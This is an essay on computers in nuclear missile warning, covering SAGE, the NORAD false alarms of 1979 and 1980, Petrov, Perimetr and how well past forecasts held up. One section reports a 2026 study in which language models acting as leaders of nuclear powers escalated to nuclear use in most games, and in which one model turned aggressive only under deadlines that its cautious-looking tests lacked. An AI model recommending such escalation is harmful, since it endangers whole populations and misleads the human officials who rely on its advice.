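Officers who watch for missiles may have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real. From the 1950s the United States, and later the Soviet Union, used computers to collect and sort the signals they used to make that judgement. Supporters expected computers to make warnings faster and more reliable, while critics predicted that a computer error would one day start a nuclear war.

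### From air defence to missile warning

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was the first large computer network in nuclear defence. Radar stations across North America sent it data over telephone lines, and from 1958 computers at about two dozen centres combined the data into a single picture of the sky. Operators pointed a light gun at a blip on the screen to call up its speed and height, decided whether it was a Soviet bomber, and assigned a fighter or a missile to it. The computer calculated the interception course and could radio it to a fighter's autopilot. By the time the network was complete, in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union was building ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not intercept.

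Detecting missiles took other sensors. Large radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. In the 1970s, satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines increased this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). From 1972, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, linked these sensors through its computers. NORAD passed the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

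War planners also used computers to match weapons with thousands of targets and to time the attacks so that one American explosion would not destroy the next American bomber. Electronics also protected the weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe because he feared that an allied officer or a rogue crew might use one without permission. Later versions require a multi-digit code and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Missile submarines were exempt from the locks until the late 1990s.

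### Hopes and fears

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, suggested in 1950 that work on chess programs would soon lead to machines that could make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. The air force funded some of the earliest AI programs a few years later, according to Geist and Lohn. Most officers had a more modest hope, that computers would give them longer warning of an attack. Longer warning would let bombers take off before missiles hit their bases and give a president time to find out whether an alarm was real.

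In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automated retaliation. A device that could destroy all human life would be buried deep underground and wired to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off. The device would terrify an enemy, and its use would not depend on anyone's resolve, so in theory it was an excellent deterrent. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and one fault might kill everyone. He meant it as an example of how not to plan for nuclear war, but novelists and film-makers took up the idea.

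By the 1980s computer scientists were worrying about existing systems. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) expected the danger to come in a crisis rather than from a single fault in quiet times. In a crisis, officers would be slower to dismiss a warning, and each side would see the other's forces go on alert and respond in kind. He therefore treated the American and Soviet forces as one tightly connected system, and compared the risk with the mobilisations that led to the First World War. He also objected to launch on warning, because a government that distrusted its sensors would adopt the policy only during a crisis, and would then rely on them when it most needed to be careful.

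The software engineer David Parnas resigned in 1985 from a Pentagon panel on computing for President Reagan's missile defence plan. He argued that nobody could trust the software, however skilled the programmers. They could not know in advance what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, could not test the program in a real attack, and would have no time to correct it during a battle lasting at most an hour or two. He did not think AI would help, since the expert systems of the time relied on rules of thumb that failed unpredictably. The United States never built the full system, so his forecast was never tested directly. But in February 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile defence battery in Saudi Arabia let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, a day before the corrected software arrived.

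Another computer scientist, Brian Cantwell Smith, asked whether mathematical proof could make such programs safe. Smith (1985) noted that proofs already covered small operating systems, but a proof only shows that a program matches its specification. The specification can still be wrong about the world. On 5 October 1960, for example, NORAD's new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Officers quickly saw that the report was false. Borning explains that the error occurred because nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

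The physicist Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, accepted in Scientific American (1984) that good equipment and training would never remove all uncertainty about how a command system would perform in a nuclear war. But he complained that the debate offered many warnings and few practical suggestions for making failure less likely.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, a figure the National Security Archive takes from declassified records. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. But the satellites and radars had detected no launches, and the alert ended after about six minutes.

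NORAD was using software that simulated an attack to test its computers, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the US government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

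A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to show the lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Borning points out that the messages lacked the standard codes that let a computer detect such errors.

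Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated a false alert and describe it minute by minute in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless ordered about 100 bomber crews to start their engines. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

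The officers decided within minutes that the data were false. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in Hawaii took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because the alert procedure was still running.

NORAD then left its equipment unchanged to try to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) described the new data as almost identical to the earlier data.

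One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. At three in the morning William Odom, a military assistant, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were in the air. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked for confirmation. Odom called back and said there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June is more likely, because the November alarm came mid-morning.

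The best-known Soviet false alarm, which Rombach retells in the collection by Ahmed and colleagues, occurred on 26 September 1983. The year before, the Soviet Union had rushed into service a group of infrared satellites called Oko, which were meant to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to 30. The system reported five American missiles, and its computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight had reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana and into a satellite's sensor.

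Petrov knew that the satellites often malfunctioned, and he did not expect the United States to start a war with five missiles. The satellites' backup optical telescopes showed nothing. He was also not the only safeguard. The General Staff asked for clarification, and Soviet leaders would probably have waited 10 to 15 minutes for radars to confirm the attack. But people could also see a threat where there was none. Three weeks earlier, Soviet air defences had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

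### Perimetr and the machine that measured weakness

The Soviet Union went furthest in automating retaliation. Between 1974 and 1984 its engineers worked on a command system that would retaliate even if an American strike killed the leadership. Soviet officers were uneasy about letting a computer decide, and the military chose Perimetr (also written Perimeter) over the fully automatic Dead Hand. Perimetr would act only if three conditions held:

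1. Soviet leaders had switched it on in advance.
2. It had lost contact with the political and military leadership.
3. Sensors that measured light, radioactivity, ground shocks and air pressure had registered nuclear explosions.

Officers in a deep bunker would then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The US Air Force had rockets for a similar purpose, but without the automation.

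A false radar track or a patch of sunlit cloud could not have met these conditions. In that respect Perimetr was safer than launch on warning, and it gave leaders a reason to wait, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival. Its weak point was the crew in the bunker, who would have had almost no information beyond what the system gave them and no superior to ask. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people would control the launch orders with so much automation around them. Valery Yarynich, the former Soviet colonel who revealed the system, wondered instead whether anyone would launch after half the world had already been destroyed.

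Soviet intelligence also used a computer to try to predict an attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, the KGB was already running a computer model that weighed some 40,000 measures of military, economic and political strength and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet officials felt safe at 60 or 70 per cent and saw 40 as dangerous. By 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45.

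Officials treated a fall in the model's score as a measure of the danger of attack, although the score reflected Soviet economic and technical decline and contained no direct evidence of American plans. KGB officers abroad also watched for a list of suspicious signs. In November 1983 NATO practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and another collection from the National Security Archive shows that parts of the exercise matched the list. Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. The Soviet model is a more useful precedent than Perimetr for using AI to predict an enemy's intentions, because its conclusion could be wrong even when its arithmetic was correct.

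The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment was an American expert-system project for targeting Soviet mobile launchers. It would have left the attack to bomber crews, and no machine had authority to launch, but a working version would still have threatened the Soviet second-strike capability.

### Checks that worked, or luck

In each of the three alarms, people noticed the error before anyone took an irrevocable step. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, and Borning, despite his fears, agreed. American officers had a lot of practice with alarms. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual sensor readings, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went up to the next level, which brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none reached the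 final level, which would have brought in the president.

The safeguards also improved after each failure. In June 1980 no fighters took off, and the president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Afterwards NORAD installed a screen that let its officers see, for the first time, what they were sending to the other command posts. It also gave test messages a different format from real warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's messages against data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers, under most conditions. The Soviet Union placed a warning satellite in a different orbit as a cross-check.

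In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied the theory of normal accidents to nuclear forces and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. He doubted that military organisations learn well from their failures, because officers protect their reputations and would rather blame a cheap chip or a careless operator than the design. He also argued that safety measures can themselves cause accidents. The American alarms fit this argument closely, since the false data came from a test program in 1979 and, in 1980, from messages meant to check the lines.

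Sagan found a similar case in his research on the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. NORAD learned that the report was false only when no explosion followed. In 1979, test data again got into the live warning system.

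Records from the 1980s further support Sagan. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt computers that were not up to the task. In testimony in 1985, GAO said that the earlier false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and put the cost of the repairs at more than 16 million dollars. A summary of that testimony, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, adds that false events were still occurring. The explanation for the June 1980 false warning was also uncertain, because the suspect circuit could not be made to fail again in tests, as the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter.

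Both accounts are right about part of the record. The checks worked in 1979 and 1980, and they worked for reasons that engineers can describe. But those years were calm enough for officers to assume that an alarm was false. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm. If the sensors never miss an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

*a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*]

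Suppose the chance of a false alarm on a given day is 1 in 200, roughly NORAD's rate in the 18 months to June 1980. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm has about 1 chance in 5,000 of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm has a 67 per cent chance of being real. That falls to 2 per cent if a separate set of radars, which would miss a real attack only once in 100 times, shows nothing. Staff at a warning centre can use common sense to dismiss a false alarm in peacetime, but in a crisis they need independent sensors and enough time to check them.

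Even independent reports can all be misleading at the same time by coincidence. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez Crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet on the move. One general feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. It was luck that no alarm as convincing as the one in November 1979 came during a crisis like that of 1962, and a better display at NORAD would not have changed that.

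### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Rombach thinks the cases of Petrov and Perimetr have focused the debate about AI on automatic launch. He also finds that writers get the cases wrong. Some describe Perimetr as fully automatic, although its final step needed an officer. Others treat the 1983 alarm as a failure of automation, although people cannot see infrared light or radar waves and must rely on machines to detect missiles. He suggests that an AI system that combined several sensors might have judged the alarm false, as Petrov did, and that it makes little sense to judge such a system by Soviet equipment more than 40 years old.

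He makes the same complaint about two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The first crew trusted a computer that had classified the Tornado as a missile. The army then put its launchers on standby so that they could not fire by themselves. The second crew, facing a false missile track, switched a launcher to "ready", which in automatic mode amounted to an order to fire. Army investigators blamed automation bias, and the crews had too little training to supervise the system. Rombach accepts this but lists five airliners that air defences have shot down through human error, and asks how AI might prevent such mistakes.

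These stories illustrate a mechanism that does not depend on the age of the equipment: real attacks are too rare to learn from, people come to trust a machine that is usually right, and there is little time to check. He is right that the stories are not evidence against every use of AI.

Data on real attacks is scarcer than data on false alarms. Russia now has decades of records of sunlight, clouds and other natural effects that can trigger false satellite warnings, and an algorithm could learn from them to recognise a repeat of the 1983 false alarm. It could not learn in the same way what a real nuclear attack looks like, or recognise a source of error that nobody had yet recorded, such as the moon in the 1960 false alarm.

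A more accurate warning system does not always make the whole arrangement safer, because officers may trust it too much. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew how bad it was. An officer whose system has been right for ten years has less reason to doubt it. Suppose a new system produces one-tenth as many false alarms as the old one, but officers believe 20 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent. They would then believe twice as many false alarms as before. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones in a warning centre.

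Rombach replies, with good reason, that AI could give leaders more time to think by combining data faster. But Borning had already seen the risk in the 1980s, when engineers began to automate "data fusion". He wrote that as data increased and deadlines shortened, people would have less time to check the computer's output, and the computer would usually not indicate that it had gone beyond its limits. Such checks mattered in the false alarm of June 1980, when officers caught the error because they could compare NORAD's processed message with the raw sensor data, and because different command posts saw different things. A single AI system that merged every source and sent the same assessment to every screen would remove both clues unless its designers deliberately kept them.

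Engineers disagree about whether AI can be made reliable enough. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* proposes banning AI, and any other technology for which engineers cannot assure safety, from critical nuclear systems, and using simple hardware instead of software where possible. Fishberg, Rombach's fellow contributor, is more hopeful, reporting that researchers can now prove that certain kinds of AI will never fail under standard operating conditions. Smith's objection still applies, because such proofs don't cover the situations that nobody listed as standard, which matter most in early warning.

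No nuclear state has publicly confirmed using machine learning to judge its missile warnings, so there is no operating record to compare with NORAD's. The clearest current uses are narrower, such as adjusting a radar to changes in weather and background noise. Rombach's optimism seems justified for those uses, provided that officers can still see what each sensor detected.

### Language models in simulated crises

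There is more evidence about how AI might advise leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) act as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

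On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program simulated accidents by replacing 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions with more violent ones, and only the side that had the accident knew.

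At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure of 95 per cent to threats alone, which understates the result. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
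|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide but limited nuclear campaign in the other. No model picked any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. After a nuclear-level action, the other side reduced its level of violence only 25 per cent of the time.

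GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost every time to the other models. In games with a fixed final turn it won 75 per cent of the time and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A government that tested such a model only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

The game's rules partly explain the violence. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won outright, so concessions tended to lose. Nuclear strikes harmed no population in the game. Some prompts also included a warning that the aggressor's opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Newer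 models have since replaced all three models in the study.

The study also had no human players. Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games such as Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. It favors detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human players.

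Payne does not expect anyone to give a chatbot control of missiles. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and that this will increase. Official promises of human control would still allow such advice. His results cannot predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis, but they show that reframing a problem can make a cautious model aggressive. A missile warning imposes the kind of deadline that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, and it leaves officials little time to question the advice. Researchers could test that combination by giving human teams a model's recommendation during a simulated false alarm and measuring how often they follow it.

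## How accurate the forecasts were

Gerard Smith's warning about multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) and the forecast of a missile gap are famous because of how they turned out, so neither is much of a guide to how well people usually foresaw the effects of a new technology. Supporters of limits on military AI can cite the warning, and people who think the fears are exaggerated can cite the missile gap.

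Most of these forecasts combine claims about what a weapon or system will be able to do by a certain date, how governments will respond, and whether war will become more or less likely. One claim can be right while the others are wrong. For example, Arleigh Burke was right that missile submarines could hide, but wrong that they would spare the United States from building large numbers of other missiles.

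### Rules for scoring

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* names imprecise wording as a common obstacle, and adds that even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the facts are secret or nobody recorded them. Team B, the outside panel that reviewed American intelligence in 1976, is an example. In the extracts in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), the panel says it is describing what the Soviet leaders were striving for and not judging their chances of success, so no later event could have proved its description wrong.

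The verdicts below follow these rules:

1. A capability claim is right if the technology could do what the forecaster said by the date given, or within 20 years if there was no date. It is partly right if the technology worked but fell short in an important respect.
2. A response claim is right if governments acted as the forecaster expected. It is partly right if they did so late or only in part, or if they may have acted for other reasons.
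3. A claim about war can be scored only if there is evidence that the risk of war rose or fell.

A claim is untested if it concerns a situation that never arose.

### Ten forecasts

| Forecast | Claim | What happened | Capability | Response | War risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVs, hopeful: Henry Kissinger, 1972 | The American lead in warheads will last until 1977, and a contest in technology will favour the United States | The United States still had more warheads in 1978, but the Soviet Union had more on land-based missiles | Right | Wrong | No claim |
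| MIRVs, fearful: Gerard Smith and his agency, 1969 | By 1978 the largest Soviet missile could carry eight warheads accurate enough to threaten silos; the arms race will move to whatever a treaty leaves out | Its successor carried eight by 1975, but they were not that accurate; both sides added thousands of warheads | Partly right | Right | Cannot be scored |
| Accuracy, hopeful: Scowcroft Commission, 1983 | Silos may lose their protection by about 2000, but bombers and submarines will still deter; the MX missile will give Moscow a reason to negotiate | Accuracy improved as expected; Moscow signed the START treaty in 1991, for several reasons | Right | Partly right | Cannot be scored |
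| Accuracy, fearful: believers in a "window of vulnerability", 1978–81 | Soviet missiles will soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American silos, and Moscow will take more risks | Soviet missiles were about ten years behind the American estimates; Moscow did not use the supposed advantage against the United States | Wrong | Wrong | Cannot be scored |
| Satellites, hopeful: Dwight Eisenhower, 1955, on photography from aircraft | Pictures will expose preparations for a surprise attack, and both sides can accept inspection from above | Satellites found bases and silos but could not show a missile in a silo being readied; Moscow refused in 1955 and accepted satellites by 1972 | Partly right | Partly right | Cannot be scored |
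| Satellites, fearful: Soviet officials, 1955 | Pictures will show the Americans what to bomb, and they will plan accordingly | In 1961 a White House study picked 88 aim points for a first strike | Right | Right | Cannot be scored |
| Submarines, hopeful: Arleigh Burke, late 1950s | A modest number of hidden submarines will deter an attack, so there will be no need to match every Soviet missile | American submarines stayed hidden, but the United States also built 1,000 Minuteman missiles | Right | Wrong | Cannot be scored |
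| Submarines, fearful: Albert Wohlstetter, 1958 | Orders will be hard to send to submarines, and missiles from the sea will give bombers very little warning | Both problems appeared, the second by the late 1960s | Right | No claim | Cannot be scored |
| Computers, hopeful: American air defence planners, 1950s | Longer warning will save the bombers and give leaders time to check an alarm | Warning of a missile attack reached 25 to 30 minutes; officers used it to check, but Moscow also used it to prepare for an early launch | Right | Partly right | Cannot be scored |
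| Computers, fearful: Alan Borning, 1987 | Warning systems will go on making errors, and in a crisis the two sides' alerts will feed each other | In 1995 Russia briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack; no comparable crisis tested the rest | Right | Untested | Cannot be scored |

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. For example, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, when believers in the window of vulnerability expected its missiles to make it bolder. But it had also sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when nobody thought it could disarm the United States. A reader who still attributes the invasion of Afghanistan to the missile balance would rate that forecast "partly right".

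Other verdicts depend on which documents have become public. Until Podvig published the Soviet test results in 2008, anyone scoring the forecasts carefully would probably have marked the claim about Soviet accuracy as right, because the only detailed figures were American. It may take as long to reliably judge claims about secret programmes, including those that use AI.

### Where the errors fell

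If a right claim counts as one point and a partly right one as half a point, the forecasts score 8 out of 10 on capability and 3.5 out of 8 on responses. At least in these cases, then, forecasters did worse on the arms race than on the technology. On responses, fearful forecasters scored 2 out of 3 and hopeful ones 1.5 out of 5. Burke expected restraint, but governments usually used whatever a new technology offered, as Smith and the Soviet officials had expected.

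Kissinger expected the American lead to survive even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs, but according to Kieninger he misjudged how quickly it would deploy them. His deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan in June 1972 that the American missiles allowed by the SALT agreement would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. Those figures became obsolete once the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs. In the briefing where he predicted a lasting American lead, Kissinger also warned senators how dangerous it would be to put "a premium on striking first", as MIRVs did.

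Predicting that an arms race would continue was much easier than predicting its size. Garthoff shows this with American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles. Between October 1954 and March 1957, intelligence agencies predicted that the first missiles would enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested one and launched Sputnik in 1957, they changed the date to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 missiles by the middle of 1961, but it had only four by then. The new evidence made the forecast worse because analysts took a successful test as a sign of rapid deployment.

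American analysts also assumed that Soviet planners wanted what American planners would have wanted. In 1954 they expected the Soviet air force to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, so that its bombers could refuel on the way to the United States. The air force acquired about 70. In 1960 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, but it built 709. Many of the targets in Europe and Asia that seemed secondary in Washington were bases from which American forces could strike the Soviet Union.

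Forecasts of Soviet forces erred in both directions. In 1974 Wohlstetter compared a decade of official American forecasts with what the Soviet Union had built, and found that most had been too low. American agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force around 1960, underestimated it through much of the 1960s, and overestimated its accuracy in the late 1970s. Correcting each forecast for the previous error would have made it worse.

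Even a good forecast of weapons can fail if the political order collapses. In 1988 the CIA forecast how Soviet nuclear forces would change by the late 1990s, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The forecast included new silo-based missiles that would become more vulnerable as American weapons improved.

### Why the risk of war resists scoring

Some officials predicted when war would be most likely. In November 1950 an American intelligence estimate placed the greatest danger between then and 1954, with a peak around 1952. Other estimates of the period looked at what a Soviet attack might achieve, usually a year and a half to two years ahead, and Garthoff observes that this date kept moving later as time passed. In December 1960 air force intelligence warned that the next 24 months would be critical, because Soviet leaders might feel strong enough to make the United States choose between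 war and backing down. The Cuban Missile Crisis came within those 24 months, but it arose from Soviet weakness rather than strength, and the Soviet Union backed down.

No nuclear war has occurred since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, but those 77 years are weaker evidence than they seem. If the risk of nuclear war is *p* in every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through 77 years without one is

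(1 − *p*)^77

| Risk per year | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 39% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

At the 95 per cent confidence level, the absence of nuclear war since 1949 rules out only an annual risk above about 3.8 per cent, so it is consistent with estimates as different as 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent. It is about 2.2 times as likely if the annual risk was 1 per cent as if it was 2 per cent. That ratio would reach 20 only after about 295 years without nuclear war.

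Isolating the effect of one technology is harder still. Suppose that MIRVs doubled the annual risk of nuclear war from 1 to 2 per cent for 20 years after 1970. The chance of avoiding war over that period would have fallen from 82 to 67 per cent, so the absence of war is only 1.2 times as likely if MIRVs did no harm as if they doubled the risk. Accuracy, warning systems and relations between the superpowers were also changing, and no statistical test could separate their effects from those of MIRVs in a single history without a war.

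Near-misses give analysts more cases to study, but people's existing beliefs affect how many they count. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how close the superpowers had come to nuclear war. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile saw many more close calls than those who thought it robust (a correlation of 0.79), and they expected more danger in the future. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored those answers, along with others from 1988.

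### What studies of forecasting have found

In the project behind Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgement, experts forecast better than chance but had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates. They did little better in their own fields than specialists from other fields did. Tetlock and colleagues reject the common summary that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The book had no evidence on forecasts more than about five years ahead.

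The longer forecasts were about slow changes. Participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also judged whether borders would change. The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

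| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes of borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. When they gave a country a chance of more than 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Only 15 proliferation specialists took part, they spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which long-range forecasts might succeed. The result shows that expertise can improve some forecasts 25 years ahead, but not that it does so for every nuclear question.

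In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the proliferation specialists put the chance at 11 per cent over 25 years, and the others at 18 per cent. These are annual risks of about 0.5 and 0.8 per cent, both well within the range consistent with the record. The specialists scored better because nobody used one. But the chance that nobody would was 89 per cent if the specialists were right and 82 per cent if the others were, so the outcome hardly favours either estimate. Had someone used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the others would have scored better, with 0.73 against 0.85 (lower is better).

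That exercise also helps guard against hindsight bias. If the Cuban crisis or the false alarm of 1979 had ended in war, people would now regard the hopeful forecasts as foolish, even though the forecasters' reasoning would have been the same. Most of the verdicts on forecasts about capabilities would not change. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for catastrophic risks, because it penalises forecasters far more heavily if they call an event nearly impossible and it then happens.

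The one fairly systematic study of military technology forecasts, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each prediction had come true, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76, close to the 0.8 that the ten nuclear forecasts scored for capability. Predictions about sensors, computing and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

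Kott and Perconti's rules were generous. Kott and Perconti left out the forecasters' caveats and counted a prediction as true if any country had the technology by 2020, even as an experiment. They also excluded nuclear weapons and strategy, and did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. An earlier study by Shannon Fye and colleagues was stricter. It allowed an error in the predicted date of no more than 30 per cent of the time the forecast looked ahead. Only 14 per cent of forecasts for more than ten years ahead passed. A nine-year forecast by Smith's agency would have failed that test, because the Soviet Union deployed eight warheads on one missile three years earlier than predicted.

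The difference in rules also helps to explain a result about AI that seems to contradict Kott and Perconti. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the specialists had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Under Kott and Perconti's rules, a forecast still counts as a success if the technology arrives far earlier than predicted. Information technology may therefore be the easiest kind to foresee in outline and still arrive sooner than people expect.

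Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events. Combining their answers improved accuracy considerably. But the people with the best short-term scores did not share a particular view of long-term dangers such as nuclear war, so a good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is no reason to trust someone's estimate of nuclear risk.

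### Missile defence as a check

All five technologies in the table entered service and worked, at least in part. Scoring only such cases makes forecasters, especially optimistic ones, look good at judging capability. Missile defence is a useful check because governments spent heavily on it for decades without being able to stop a large attack.

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, argued that a heavy American defence against Soviet missiles would not work because the Soviet Union could and would overcome it by adding offensive weapons. In March 1983 President Reagan took the opposite view, hoping that research might eventually make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and open the way to eliminating them.

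McNamara was right about the technology. The United States completed one missile defence site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months. Reagan's programme never produced the shield he described, and the few dozen interceptors now in Alaska and California are meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea.

McNamara was also largely right about how rivals would respond to missile defences. The United States used the defences around Moscow partly as an excuse for its MIRVs, but Russia and China later developed new weapons partly to get past American defences. In Krepon and colleagues' 2016 collection, Feroz Khan and Mansoor Ahmed expected Pakistan to develop multiple-warhead missiles if India developed them and also pursued even limited missile defences. Pakistan tested one in 2017, before India had tested its own.

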